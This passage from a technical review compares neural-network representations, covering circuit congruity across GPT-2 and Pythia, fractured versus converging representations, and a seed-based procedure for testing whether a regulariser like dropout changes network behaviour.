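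Heljakka and colleagues propose that representational differences can warn of disagreements that the available test inputs don't reveal. To test this, they picked the 1,000 images on which the runs' predictions varied least. The similarity of hidden activity on those images tracked the variation in predictions over the full dataset, but the variation in predictions on the same images did not. Choosing images with low variation made that second measure likely to fail. The result therefore shows that hidden activity can contain extra information, but not that it is usually the better predictor.

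Exact results for two-layer linear networks show that hidden signals can differ without ever reaching the output. This contradicts the claim that networks with different representations must disagree on some possible input. A representational difference is a reason to test more inputs, but it may have no effect on behaviour.

### Whether one explanation fits two networks

Researchers who explain how a network works usually study one trained copy, and a correct explanation of that copy may not apply to another. Sun and Toneva check this without first working out the explanation, using the comparison they had calibrated on hand-written algorithms. For a trained network, they create the variants by altering the parts outside its circuit for the task. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 when the two networks can't be told apart by their activity and 0 when they always can.

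The method was applied to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with up to about 2.9 billion weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier studies had found that the circuit models use for this task is the same within each family but differs between the two. Average congruity was 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but 0.13 between families.

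If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. Sun and Toneva give the example of Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights. However, models in one family share much of their design and training, so the result doesn't show that an explanation applies across seeds. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva explain only tentatively.

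A mistake in finding either circuit could produce variants that work differently from the original. The activity measure is also linear, so it could miss a nonlinear correspondence.

Their theory shows how the result depends on the level of detail. They call the largest possible difference between two implementations of an explanation its interpretive compression. In simplified form, they prove that

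difference between explanations ≤ compression of the first + compression of the second + difference in activity + error terms

A vague explanation fits very different networks, so its compression is high and similar activity is weak evidence about whether two such explanations agree. At the extreme, an explanation that specifies only the outputs fits every network that computes the function. Sun and Toneva also cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that one circuit can fit several high-level algorithms and that several circuits can fit one algorithm. Anyone claiming that two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore needs to specify how detailed the algorithm is, as the dispute over the Clock and Pizza networks also showed.

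### Fractured or shared representations

Researchers also dispute whether training tends to produce well-organised representations at all. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can produce the right output from a badly organised representation. They call a representation fractured if it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled if it mixes things that should be independent.

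Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the researchers could display its whole output and the activity of every hidden unit as images. Some networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In a bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without changing the rest of the face. Similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture.

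This could matter for later learning. Suppose two networks both compute a simpler function, 2|x|. One has a hidden signal |x| with an output weight of 2. The other has separate hidden units for positive and negative x, each with an output weight of 2. Further training on positive inputs, with a new target of 3|x|, then adjusts only the output weights. In the first network, the single weight becomes 3, which also makes the output correct for negative inputs. In the second, only the weight for positive inputs changes, so at x = −1 the network still outputs 2 instead of 3.

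The separate units would be an advantage if the rule had changed only for positive inputs. Which representation is better organised therefore depends on what the network has to learn next. Kumar and colleagues' argument applies best to regularities that later tasks are likely to preserve, such as the symmetry of a face.

One objection to the picture experiment is that the two groups differed in more than the training algorithm. The bred networks developed through a long series of simpler pictures that people found interesting, while gradient descent aimed directly at the final picture. A network trained on a single picture also gains little from reusing its parts, whereas a large model trained on many tasks might benefit from doing so. Kumar and colleagues consider the history of the search part of their point. They also suggest that fractured representations could cause the uneven abilities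 of large models, but there are other possible causes, and the picture experiment tested changes to weights rather than learning on new tasks.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic. It proposes that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they train on different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues found that vision networks that could do more tasks had more similar representations, and that better language models represented captions more like vision networks represented the matching images. They argue mainly that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for a model that must do many tasks. They add that larger models are more likely to find a shared solution, and that training favours simple solutions.

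"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reported low agreement between language and vision models, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and left open how much of the gap was noise. When Gröger and colleagues later corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared, although the networks still agreed on which inputs were near neighbours. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim, that models come to agree on which things are alike, better than the claim that they share a whole representation.

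Both hypotheses can be true. Most networks are trained by similar methods, so those that converge might all converge on a fractured representation. Agreement on near neighbours also doesn't show how a network would respond to new training. To test whether organisation matters, researchers could take networks with matched outputs but different representations, train them on the same new tasks, and compare how quickly they learn and what they forget.

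### A procedure for checking a regulariser

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether dropout makes an image network more dependable. The evidence so far suggests the following procedure:

1. **Change one thing.** Train one group of networks with dropout and one without, keeping the architecture, data, step size and batch size the same. Tuning the step size separately for each group would add a second difference.
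2. **Match the error.** Use trial runs to find a training loss that both groups can reach, and stop every run there. Measure this loss with dropout switched off. If the regulariser is a penalty, leave the penalty out of the measurement.
3. **Use several seeds.** Train at least ten networks per group, and report the runs that never reach the target loss.
4. **Compare the functions.** Measure prediction disagreement on held-out images for pairs within each group and for pairs with one network from each.
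5. **Compare the activity.** Choose the layers in advance, use at least two similarity measures that ignore different things, and shuffle the inputs to find the chance level.
6. **Shift the inputs.** Repeat the comparison on corrupted images and on images in which a suspected cue is missing or points to the wrong label. Report the worst run as well as the average and the spread.

The disagreement between groups needs a baseline because runs within a group also disagree. With two labels, the baseline has a simple form. If a network from the first group gives an input label 1 with probability p, and one from the second group does so with probability q, then

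disagreement between groups − average disagreement within groups = (p − q)²

For example, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, pairs of runs disagree 48% of the time in the first group, 18% in the second and 42% between groups. The between-group rate is 9 percentage points above the within-group average of 33%, and this excess equals (0.9 − 0.6)². Averaged over the test inputs, the excess measures how far the regulariser moved the typical answers. The drop from 48% to 18% shows that the regulariser also made answers more consistent across runs. The formula assumes independent runs, so pairs from different groups shouldn't share a seed.

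Ten seeds will reveal common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that none of k runs has it is (1 − p)ᵏ. Ten runs have about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 26% of runs, and a 60% chance of missing one that affects 5%. With 50 runs, the chance of missing the rarer fault falls to about 8%.

Runs that agree on every test can still share a fault. The ImageNet networks in D'Amour and colleagues' study each mislabelled about 24% of the standard test images, but pairs disagreed on only 16%. On average, a pair must therefore have given the same wrong label to at least 8% of the images. Without correct labels, training with more seeds wouldn't reveal these shared errors.

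Shared reliance on a cue is harder to detect, because the predictions can be correct on every ordinary test image. If every training image used by Lubana and colleagues had a box whose position matched its label, the networks trained from every seed might learn to rely on the box. Their predictions would match each other and the labels as long as the test images had the same boxes. They might also match on moderately pixelated images if the box was still visible. Only a test that removed or moved the box would reveal the problem, and a researcher who didn't suspect the box would have no reason to run that test.
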